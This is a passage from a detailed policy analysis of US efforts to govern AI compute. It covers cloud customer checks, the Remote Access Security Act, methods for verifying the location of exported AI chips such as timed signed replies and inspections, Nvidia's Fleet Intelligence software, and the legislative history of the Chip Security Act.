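The proposal partly covered the Delaware subsidiary that could have fallen outside Romney's bill, because cloud companies would have had to verify the foreigners who controlled it. But they would have had to report training only by foreign customers, and the subsidiary would probably have counted as American. The proposal also did not treat an American cloud company's foreign subsidiary as an American provider, so a Chinese customer might have avoided the checks by renting from such a subsidiary in Singapore, unless it was reselling its parent's services.

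Cloud companies strongly opposed the plan. They argued that skilled hackers would simply use fake identities, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks would divert effort from finding actual attackers. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the Commerce Department to handle the AI reports in a separate rule.

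The objection about fake identities is much stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker needs only a cheap server and a plausible name, but someone renting 29,000 chips must negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars or more. A separate rule for the largest AI customers, as the Chamber suggested, would have avoided most of the cost and might have been easier to finish.

The department does not appear to have finished either part. AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still listed the rule as a proposal. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, the basis for the AI reports, but his own order on identity checks was unaffected.

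### Renting a chip is not exporting it

The 2018 export control law covers goods that change hands or cross borders, but not rented computing time. BIS does not consider cloud services exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia needs a license to ship an H100 to Shanghai, but a company in Shanghai can rent one in Texas and use it over the internet. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan told the House in January 2026 that customers barred from buying a chip shouldn't be allowed to rent one.

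The *Remote Access Security Act*, by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the 2018 law. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction, through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill inserts the term throughout the 2018 law so that BIS could require licenses for remote access and penalize violations.

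The definition includes access that results from negligence. A cloud company that never asked who its customer was might therefore face a civil penalty. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors would have to prove the same level of intent as before.

The bill would restrict chip rentals only if BIS wrote a rule, and BIS could decide not to. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval. Lawler overstated the effect of his bill when he told the House in 2024 that it would prohibit all exports of chips through the cloud. The administration relaxed the rules on selling chips to China in January 2026, the month the House passed the bill, so it may be slow to use a new power over renting them.

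The bill also does not require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. But a company that needs a license to serve certain foreigners has to know which of its customers are covered, so BIS would probably have to bring back something like the checks proposed in 2024.

BIS already restricts some remote access indirectly, without the bill. Its November 2026 rule requires a license to ship chips to data centers that supply significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. Because the rule applies to shipments, it doesn't clearly cover a Chinese customer who rents chips located in Texas.

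### Two House votes and a stalled Senate bill

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) gave examples of the risks that would justify controls, including training an AI model that could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automate cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The House first passed the bill on September 9, 2024, without a recorded vote. It went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day and expired with that Congress.

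Lawler tried again in April 2025 with the US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which defined remote access as almost any use of a covered item by a foreigner over a network. The House later narrowed this by requiring the Secretary to find a serious risk, but it didn't restore the earlier examples about AI. Omitting them matters little legally, since they were only illustrations and a Secretary could still act on the same dangers, but it removed the bill's only reference to AI escaping human control.

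Those dangers came up briefly in the House debate of January 12, 2026, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, mentioned AI systems that evade human oversight, but only as something China and other rivals might train on American chips. He also said the definition was limited to people from such countries, but it covers any foreign person. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported the bill partly because Trump had rescinded a Biden rule restricting remote access and hadn't replaced it.

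The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22. It then went back to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in June. The advocacy group FDD Action supports a Senate companion, S. 3519 (FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

In June two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

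This Congress is about to end, so the defense bill is the only realistic route left for legislation on remote access. Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add his act to what appears to be the House version. Talks on the bill also involve remote-access language linked to Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The effect of that language would depend on whether it permits BIS to restrict remote access, as Lawler's text does, or requires it to. If it only permits restrictions, the decision would rest with an administration that has been loosening chip controls.

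### Who checks whom

| Proposal | Customers covered | Purpose of the check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Anyone above a compute threshold | Identity, intended use, high-risk links | Cloud company |
| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Large AI customers, American or foreign | Whether compute use matches what developers report | Cloud company |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Foreigners, however little they rent | Identity; large AI training runs | Cloud company and foreign resellers |
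| Remote Access Security Act, 2026 | Foreigners whose use could pose a serious risk | Whether to allow access | BIS |
| Cloud Security Act, 2026 | Foreign adversaries | Suspected misuse | Cloud company, if it chooses |

An American developer who rents 29,000 chips in Texas for 100 days would face a check only under the researchers' two plans. If a Chinese company rents the same number from a Malaysian-owned data center, the 2024 rule would not apply, because the seller isn't American. The Remote Access Security Act could apply, because it covers the chips regardless of which company rents them out. Congress is therefore considering more power over foreign data centers than the researchers asked for, but it isn't considering any of the domestic oversight they wanted.

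If BIS starts licensing remote access, cloud companies will need systems that identify large customers and add up how much compute each one uses. Those systems would work just as well for American customers, but Congress would probably have to pass another law before the government could require companies to use them that way.

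## How the location of an AI chip can be checked

When an exporter ships a chip abroad, BIS has no routine way to confirm where it ends up. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of those were H100-class chips, they would be enough for fifteen simultaneous training runs of 29,000 chips each. Researchers have proposed several ways to check on exported chips. The most promising is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a message, which can show that the chip is outside China but not who is using it.

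### Why researchers wanted to locate chips

The idea comes from research on governing AI through its hardware. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Aarne, Fist and Withers introduced the term "on-chip governance". The term meant using security features on AI chips to reduce the national security risks of broadly capable AI while protecting users' privacy.

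Aarne and colleagues were worried about mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. They thought export controls were a weak answer on their own, because controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American companies and encourages foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their supply chains. They wanted the White House to set up a group, led by the government's standards institute, to coordinate policy on chip security, and the Commerce Department to give chip companies a commercial reason to improve it.

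Aarne then worked with a colleague, Brass, on one such feature. Their 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, is mainly about catching smugglers, but it also describes uses that have little to do with exports. Regulators could compare each chip's location with a central register, like the ownership directory Shavit proposed. They could look for large groups of chips in one place, which might mean somebody was training a model, and roughly estimate the model's size. The paper cited the requirement in Biden's executive order to report very large clusters. Regulators could also search for stolen chips, at home or abroad. Eventually, chips whose location couldn't be verified might slow down or stop working, much as some printers reject ink cartridges sold in another region.

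IAPS listed domestic regulation as the easiest case for location checks. A large American technology company has a lot to lose if officials catch it cheating, so a check with basic security would probably be enough. But officials would need to locate chips to within a few kilometers to find clusters, and the timing method isn't that accurate yet.

Other researchers treat location as one tool among several. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it alongside a feature that could limit how many AI chips an owner can link together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how countries could check that others were keeping to an AI treaty, and noted that many of the same methods would work for domestic rules. Inspectors would first locate the chips, then rule out data centers too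 small for a large training run and check what the rest were doing. Scher and Thiergart expected this last step to be difficult, and knowing a chip's location doesn't help much with it.

### Timing a chip's reply

The method IAPS recommended builds on earlier work by engineers to check whether cloud companies were keeping customers' data in the country they had promised. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took.

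No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and come back, so:

maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 8 milliseconds. Signals travel at most 300 km per millisecond and must go both ways, so the chip can be at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2, or 1,200 km, away. Hainan, the island province in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in southern China or anywhere north of it. But it could still be outside Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,200 km.

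The chip needs a moment to compute its signature, and messages often wait in queues or take detours. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but officials can learn very little from a slow one. In data that IAPS used, a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than a round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of more than 53,000 km, which exceeds the Earth's circumference.

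Light travels more slowly in fiber-optic cable, at about 200 km per millisecond. Using that speed in the formula reduces the Singapore limit to 800 km, but assumes that the message went by ordinary cable all the way. IAPS used the cable speed in a case study with a server in Osaka. Messages between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so officials could infer that a chip in Tokyo was within 933 km of the server, making a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which raised the limit to 4,848 km and would have given officials a reason to investigate.

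At the full speed of light, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be about 1,400 km. Shanghai is within that limit, about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a legal chip would narrowly fail the check. IAPS thought that using the higher speed might cause failures like this more than half the time. Many chips would also tend to fail together, since thousands in one data center share the same connection. The simplest remedy is a closer server. With one in Tokyo, the chip would probably have passed easily.

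Chips near the border of a restricted country need the closest servers. Gdansk, Poland, is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond to rule out that a chip is in Kaliningrad. IAPS suggested several servers for each region far from China and Russia, such as Africa and South America, and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia.

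It expected a few dozen servers to be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, not counting staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the top figure is less than a fifth of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations.

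IAPS thought Nvidia and AMD could probably add a location check through a firmware update, using security modules already in their chips. Chips that meter their own use would take years longer, according to the timeline Ansari cites. The chip industry's trade association has called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster of Illinois says Nvidia privately told him it could implement it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

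Accuracy is a more lasting limit. CSET estimates that the check can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A message travels 32 km through cable and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a tiny delay affects the estimate. The check can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centers, but this doesn't matter if the only question is whether a chip is in China.

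### Inspections, satellites and company records

An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips and read their serial numbers. This is the most accurate check, at least on the day of the visit, and Scher and Thiergart pointed out that governments could start inspections immediately. It is also the most intrusive, because the owner has to let the inspector in and, if the data center is abroad, the local government may have to agree too. Scher and Thiergart suggested leaving security cameras to check that the chips stay there.

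Inspections are expensive because somebody has to travel to every site. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that chip companies used to do something similar, having employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to the customer. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, examining all 29,000 chips in one large data center would take 29 inspectors a year. The real figure would be lower, because reading serial numbers is quicker than the examination he had in mind and inspectors could check a sample.

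Satellite positioning can locate a device to within 3 to 100 meters under good conditions, but data centers are full of metal and electronic interference, and AI chips would need extra hardware to receive the signal. Civilian satellite signals are unencrypted and easy to fake, so the check works best with owners who don't want to cheat. It also reveals the exact site, which honest owners may prefer to keep private. A chip could be located from nearby radio masts, the way phone companies locate handsets, but this method isn't secure enough against a determined smuggler either.

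Officials could also rely on company attestation, in which the owner reports where its chips are, ideally with software that makes each chip sign a statement about itself. This costs very little and doesn't require an outsider to enter the building. A signed statement is good evidence that a chip is genuine, but without something like a timed reply, officials still have to trust the owner about where the chip is.

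| Method | Cost | Accuracy | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Highest, and rises with every visit | Exact on the day of the visit | Access to the data center |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna at each site or on each chip | 3 to 100 meters in good conditions | The exact location |
| Company attestation | Very low | As good as the company's honesty | Data about its equipment |
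| Timed reply | From under $1 million over several years to $12.5 million a year | About 20 miles at best | A rough location |

American investigators have secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can help investigators build a case against one smuggling ring, but BIS can't use them to locate chips in other shipments.

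### The CSET study of October 2026

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most thorough comparison so far. Feldgoise told Tavenner that two features of the trade help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but other companies make them outside the United States, where American police can't easily intervene. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it.

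BIS uses licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own admissions of violations and visits to buyers to look for diverted chips. It catches smugglers this way. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but nobody knows what share of the total that is. According to the CSET researchers, location checks would point investigators to chips that weren't where they should be and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. The researchers don't think anyone can know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

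One review of ways to check a chip's location covers on-site, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three electronic methods: satellite positioning, the networks around the chip, and timed replies. By its criteria, a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and timed replies currently meet all four. Every other method falls short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

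The researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, calculating each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario.

The result depends on the researchers' scenarios, and they had to guess how much smuggling there was. But the guess should affect the ranking less than the totals, because both methods would find more chips if smugglers were diverting more. The difference in cost also makes sense, because the servers can test thousands of chips repeatedly once they are running, while every inspection takes another trip.

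CSET's researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. For now, that means inspections or timed replies, but a company that develops a better method could use it instead. The researchers would use inspections mainly to follow up on suspicious results. For example, a chip in Bangkok with a slow connection and a chip in Shenzhen might both fail the timing check, and an inspector would have to check where each one is.

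Timed replies also rely on each chip keeping its key secret, which Scher and Thiergart considered the main security problem. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing a chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a secret key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A law requiring one particular design would make it harder for companies to switch to an improvement like this.

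IAPS and the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, think location checks could help American companies sell more chips. If BIS could see that chips sold to Malaysia stayed in Malaysia, it would have less reason to restrict the whole country. That is plausible, but the companies would benefit only if BIS loosened its rules, and in November 2026 it tightened them for Malaysia and four other countries.

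### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025, is optional and meant mainly to help customers keep large numbers of chips running well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional tool might not do much to stop smugglers.

The software is free. A small program on the customer's server sends Nvidia readings of power use, temperature, faults and other conditions. It can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the program's code so customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the software also checks that each chip is genuine and unaltered. The chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects.

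None of this shows where the chip is, so the system estimates its location from the signal delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the result is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address.

The signed check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-center chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers can still monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, but Nvidia can't confirm their identity in the same way. BIS made the H200 easier to export to China in January 2026.

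On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported earlier that month that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery to check its products.

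The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia hadn't announced when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also hasn't committed to sharing the data with BIS outside of audits.

The requirement also doesn't cover the part of the trade that worries CSET. If a reseller diverts a chip before it reaches a cloud company, nobody will install the software on it. Nvidia could notice the missing chip by comparing its sales records with the chips that report, but it would then be investigating its own sales. The Chip Security Act would legally require location verification for advanced chips, so it would no longer depend on Nvidia's policy.

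Some critics think tracking is the wrong approach whoever runs it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible on a large scale. That objection is fairly weak, since officials don't need to follow a chip constantly to learn whether it has gone to China. The article's other argument, that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. A timed reply would look the same in both cases, and only the cloud company's records would show BIS who the customer was.

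## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on the advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. Nvidia could drop its own location checks at any time, and a reseller who plans to smuggle chips has no reason to take part in them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and it is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the defense bill. Its drafters weakened it by giving the Commerce Department twice as long to act and letting the department accept a company's signed statement as a check. In the summer of 2025 they also cut a required study of how to tell what a chip is computing, which was the part of the bill closest to Shavit's proposal.

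### The bill of May 2025

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on May 8, 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House a week later. Both versions covered the advanced chips on BIS's control list, such as the H100, and computers that contain them, such as a server with eight H100s.

Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every such chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The rule would not have covered chips already in use abroad until someone re-exported or transferred them. The bill said only that a chip security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, so the Secretary would have had to decide which mechanisms were adequate.

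License holders would also have had to notify BIS once they had credible information that a chip was not at the location given in its license application, that a different user had it, or that someone had tampered with it.

The Act would have let the Secretary keep a record of where every exported chip was and who was using it. This record would have resembled the directory of chip owners that Shavit proposed in 2023, but it would have been optional and covered only chips abroad.

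Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was almost identical to Cotton's, but omitted the Defense Department's role in later studies. Neither version limited the Secretary's power to require a "kill switch", a way to disable a chip remotely. Both required the Secretary to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work.

### What the committee approved

A draft substitute of July 15, 2025, the U.S. Congress' redrafted *Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the first deadlines and listed four kinds of acceptable check:

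- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips
- timed replies to a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary finds can verify a chip's location with "significant confidence"

Amazon could use a certificate for its own data center in Malaysia if the Secretary agreed that Amazon kept continuous and secure control of the chips. A Malaysian-owned company would need one of the other methods.

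The committee's March 2026 version kept this flexible approach. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the possible checks as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses and compares their deadlines with those of the original bill.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026 |
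|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | AI chips on BIS's list, and computers containing them | The same, but the Secretary may limit this to products marketed for AI data centers | Advanced AI chips under export control |
| Checks and reporting start | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
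| Accepted checks | Not specified | Audits, certificates, timed replies, others | Audits, certificates, timed replies, others |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern, including signs of tampering |
| Disabling chips remotely | No limit | Nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require it | The Secretary need not require any additional mechanism |
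| Study of further mechanisms | Within a year; the Secretary must require suitable ones | Within two years; the Secretary must require suitable ones | Within two years; the Secretary may require suitable ones |

The change in the reporting duty matters more than the longer deadlines. Suppose an exporter has a license to send 1,000 chips to a company in Kuala Lumpur, which resells them to a firm in Bangkok. Under the May version, the exporter would have to report the resale as soon as it had credible information about it, because both the location and the user had changed. Under the March clause, it may have nothing to report if a nearby server confirms that the chips are still far from China.

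If the chips never come online, the exporter has no credible information about where they went, so the May version would not have required it to report them. The committee's text requires a report whenever the checks fail to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to repair a faulty check. A smuggler is unlikely to switch on software that would reveal where the chips are, so the committee's text should be better at detecting missing chips. It is worse at catching a chip that stays in Malaysia but ends up serving a Chinese company, which the May version treated as diversion to another user.

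The Act's effect still depends largely on which checks BIS accepts. In CSET's October comparison, only on-site inspections and timed replies met every criterion. If BIS accepted certificates alone, it would rely on companies to report on themselves, as Biden's executive order did for training runs.

BIS would not have enough staff to inspect the chips itself. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process license applications and look for unlicensed exporters. Even if all ten only inspected chips, at Shavit's rate of 1,000 a year each, in a year they would inspect about a third of the chips in one 29,000-chip data center.

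The July draft also gave the industry some protection. Its requirements would apply to Nvidia, which designs its chips, but not to TSMC, which only manufactures them. The Secretary could suspend the requirements if foreign chips became common enough to undermine the act. Before doing so, the Secretary would have to try extending American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology, and then give Congress seven days' notice.

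### The study of what chips compute

As originally written, Cotton's and Huizenga's bills also ordered a study of mechanisms beyond location checks. They named three kinds: protection against tampering, "workload verification methods", and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. The bills didn't define workload verification, but the term most naturally means checking what a chip computes, for example whether it is training a large model or answering customers' questions. Shavit's inspections are one way to do this.

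For each method, the Secretary would have had to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating the method on a large scale. Congress would have received an unclassified report within a year. If the Secretary judged a method appropriate, every covered chip would have needed it within two years of the study. The study concerned exported chips, but its findings about hardware would have been just as useful to a domestic regulator.

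The U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a redraft that Huizenga prepared in August for that year's defense bill, cut workload verification and changes to smuggled chips from the required study. It lists only protection against tampering and "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. The Secretary could therefore still study workloads, but wouldn't have to. The redraft also changed one of the study's aims from preventing, hindering and detecting unauthorized use of chips to detecting their diversion.

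The August draft gives the Secretary two years to finish the study but, apparently by mistake, requires a report to Congress on the results after one year. The committee's version changed the Secretary's duty to require better mechanisms into an option, so the Secretary can ignore the results.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law had also warned that the government might use the two deleted items to slow chips down or shut them off. Huizenga later said that technical help from the administration and feedback from industry had improved the bill, though he didn't connect either to the deletions.

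The bill leaves out the kind of check Shavit designed, and supporters now present that as a strength. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group that works on the dangers of AI, reassures chip buyers in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the "CSA verifies where chips are, not what they compute."

### The sponsors and their evidence

The House bill's original sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. In the Senate, PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* lists ten cosponsors as of February 2026, six of them Republicans. They include two senators who had already supported rules for American developers. Josh Hawley had proposed government testing of AI models less than three months before he signed on, and Maggie Hassan had cosponsored Romney's bill five months before she signed on.

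Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is the sponsor with the most technical experience. He worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before he entered politics. He told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster's first plan went further than the bill he later cosponsored, because it would also have stopped chips from starting up without a license under export rules.

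In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. If the rule also applied inside the United States, it would be much closer to the enforcement that Sastry and colleagues described.

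The main argument for the Chip Security Act is that advanced chips are being smuggled into China. The House committee on China says the bill responds to its report, which concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 over 2024 and 2025. If both estimates are right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025. Both figures are large, but neither is likely to be exact because smugglers hide what they do.

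Soon after Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Fortune. He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems, with 72 AI chips, weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. But smugglers can ship a system that size through ordinary freight companies.

In March 2026, prosecutors made the denial much harder to believe. They indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The committee approved the bill a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On March 25, the day before the vote, the Justice Department announced that two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted to send China 600 chips worth $170 million,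 according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, while the 2024 estimate implies a price of $36,000 to $50,000. Since $283,000 is closer to the cost of an eight-chip server, the number of chips may be higher than 600.

The same editorial describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An inspector who came on a known date and read the labels might have been fooled. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. A timed reply would be harder to fake this way, because a dummy server doesn't have the secret key needed to sign the message.

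Sen. Tom Cotton cited smuggling cases in a March letter. He conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that the smugglers' methods of concealment called for more modern enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to expose very few additional people and companies to penalties, though the checks could deter smugglers whom prosecutors never catch.

### The AI Action Plan and the committee vote

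The bill's sponsors also linked it to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan recommended that agencies work with industry to explore location checks that could show whether advanced chips were in countries of concern. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that his bill "directly supports" the plan's recommendations. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the China committee, said it would advance the plan by implementing location verification.

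The bill goes a little further than the plan, which recommended exploring the technology but didn't ask Congress to require it. Still, the plan let Republicans vote for a new duty on American companies and describe it as Trump's policy. Biden's reporting rule had no comparable presidential support after he left office.

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," and mentioned the role of AI chips on the battlefield and in decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither Mast nor Huizenga nor Moolenaar mentioned the risk that an American company might lose control of its own model.

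The committee held a recorded vote of 42 to 0 on March 26, according to the official list of actions reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the same count. Bloomberg Law instead reported a voice vote, in which individual votes aren't counted, but its reporter may have been describing an earlier vote at the same meeting.

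### Could chip companies comply?

Three weeks before the vote, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said his group couldn't support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026)). In a letter to the committee, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to have industry and the government's standards institute evaluate the technology before imposing any requirements.

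Nvidia belongs to Neuffer's association. Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, so his recollection alone doesn't settle the question.

There is better public evidence that location verification can work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software for it is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to verify the chips' locations during BIS audits, which suggests that it thinks the checks can work.

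The industry groups also wanted proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. But companies can't prove that until they deploy it worldwide, which most have had little reason to do so far. A trial in a few countries would be a reasonable compromise, and the one-year deadline leaves some time for it.

They also objected that chips in data centers with no internet connection can't respond to a distant server. That was a fair criticism of the May bill, which required location verification on every chip without saying how. The later versions address it by accepting audits and certificates. This also makes Neuffer's complaint about "on-chip mechanisms" less relevant, since a company could comply without changing its chips.

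### Security holes and suspicion of backdoors

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law was more worried that the checks could create security risks even if they worked. Chip companies sell the same products to American hospitals, banks and military bases, so a hacker who found a flaw in the tracking software might learn where the most sensitive chips are or shut them down.

Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen in. The next year, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the government's access system. Only one commercial phone used the chip.

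A timed reply differs from the Clipper chip because it gives no one access to the owner's data. The Action Fund adds that the owner would control the software, and that chips already use similar signed messages to prove they are genuine. But any new program can contain a bug, and a list of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies.

The Action Fund overstates its case when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It cites a clause saying that nothing in the act may be construed as requiring them, but that clause only means that Congress isn't ordering the Secretary to demand a kill switch. It doesn't stop the Secretary from choosing one, though Congress could ban them in a single sentence.

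The fund also says companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they had a problem to report. But every version of the bill lets the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help inspectors verify a future AI treaty. The record worries privacy advocates, but it would also be the bill's most useful feature for international oversight of AI.

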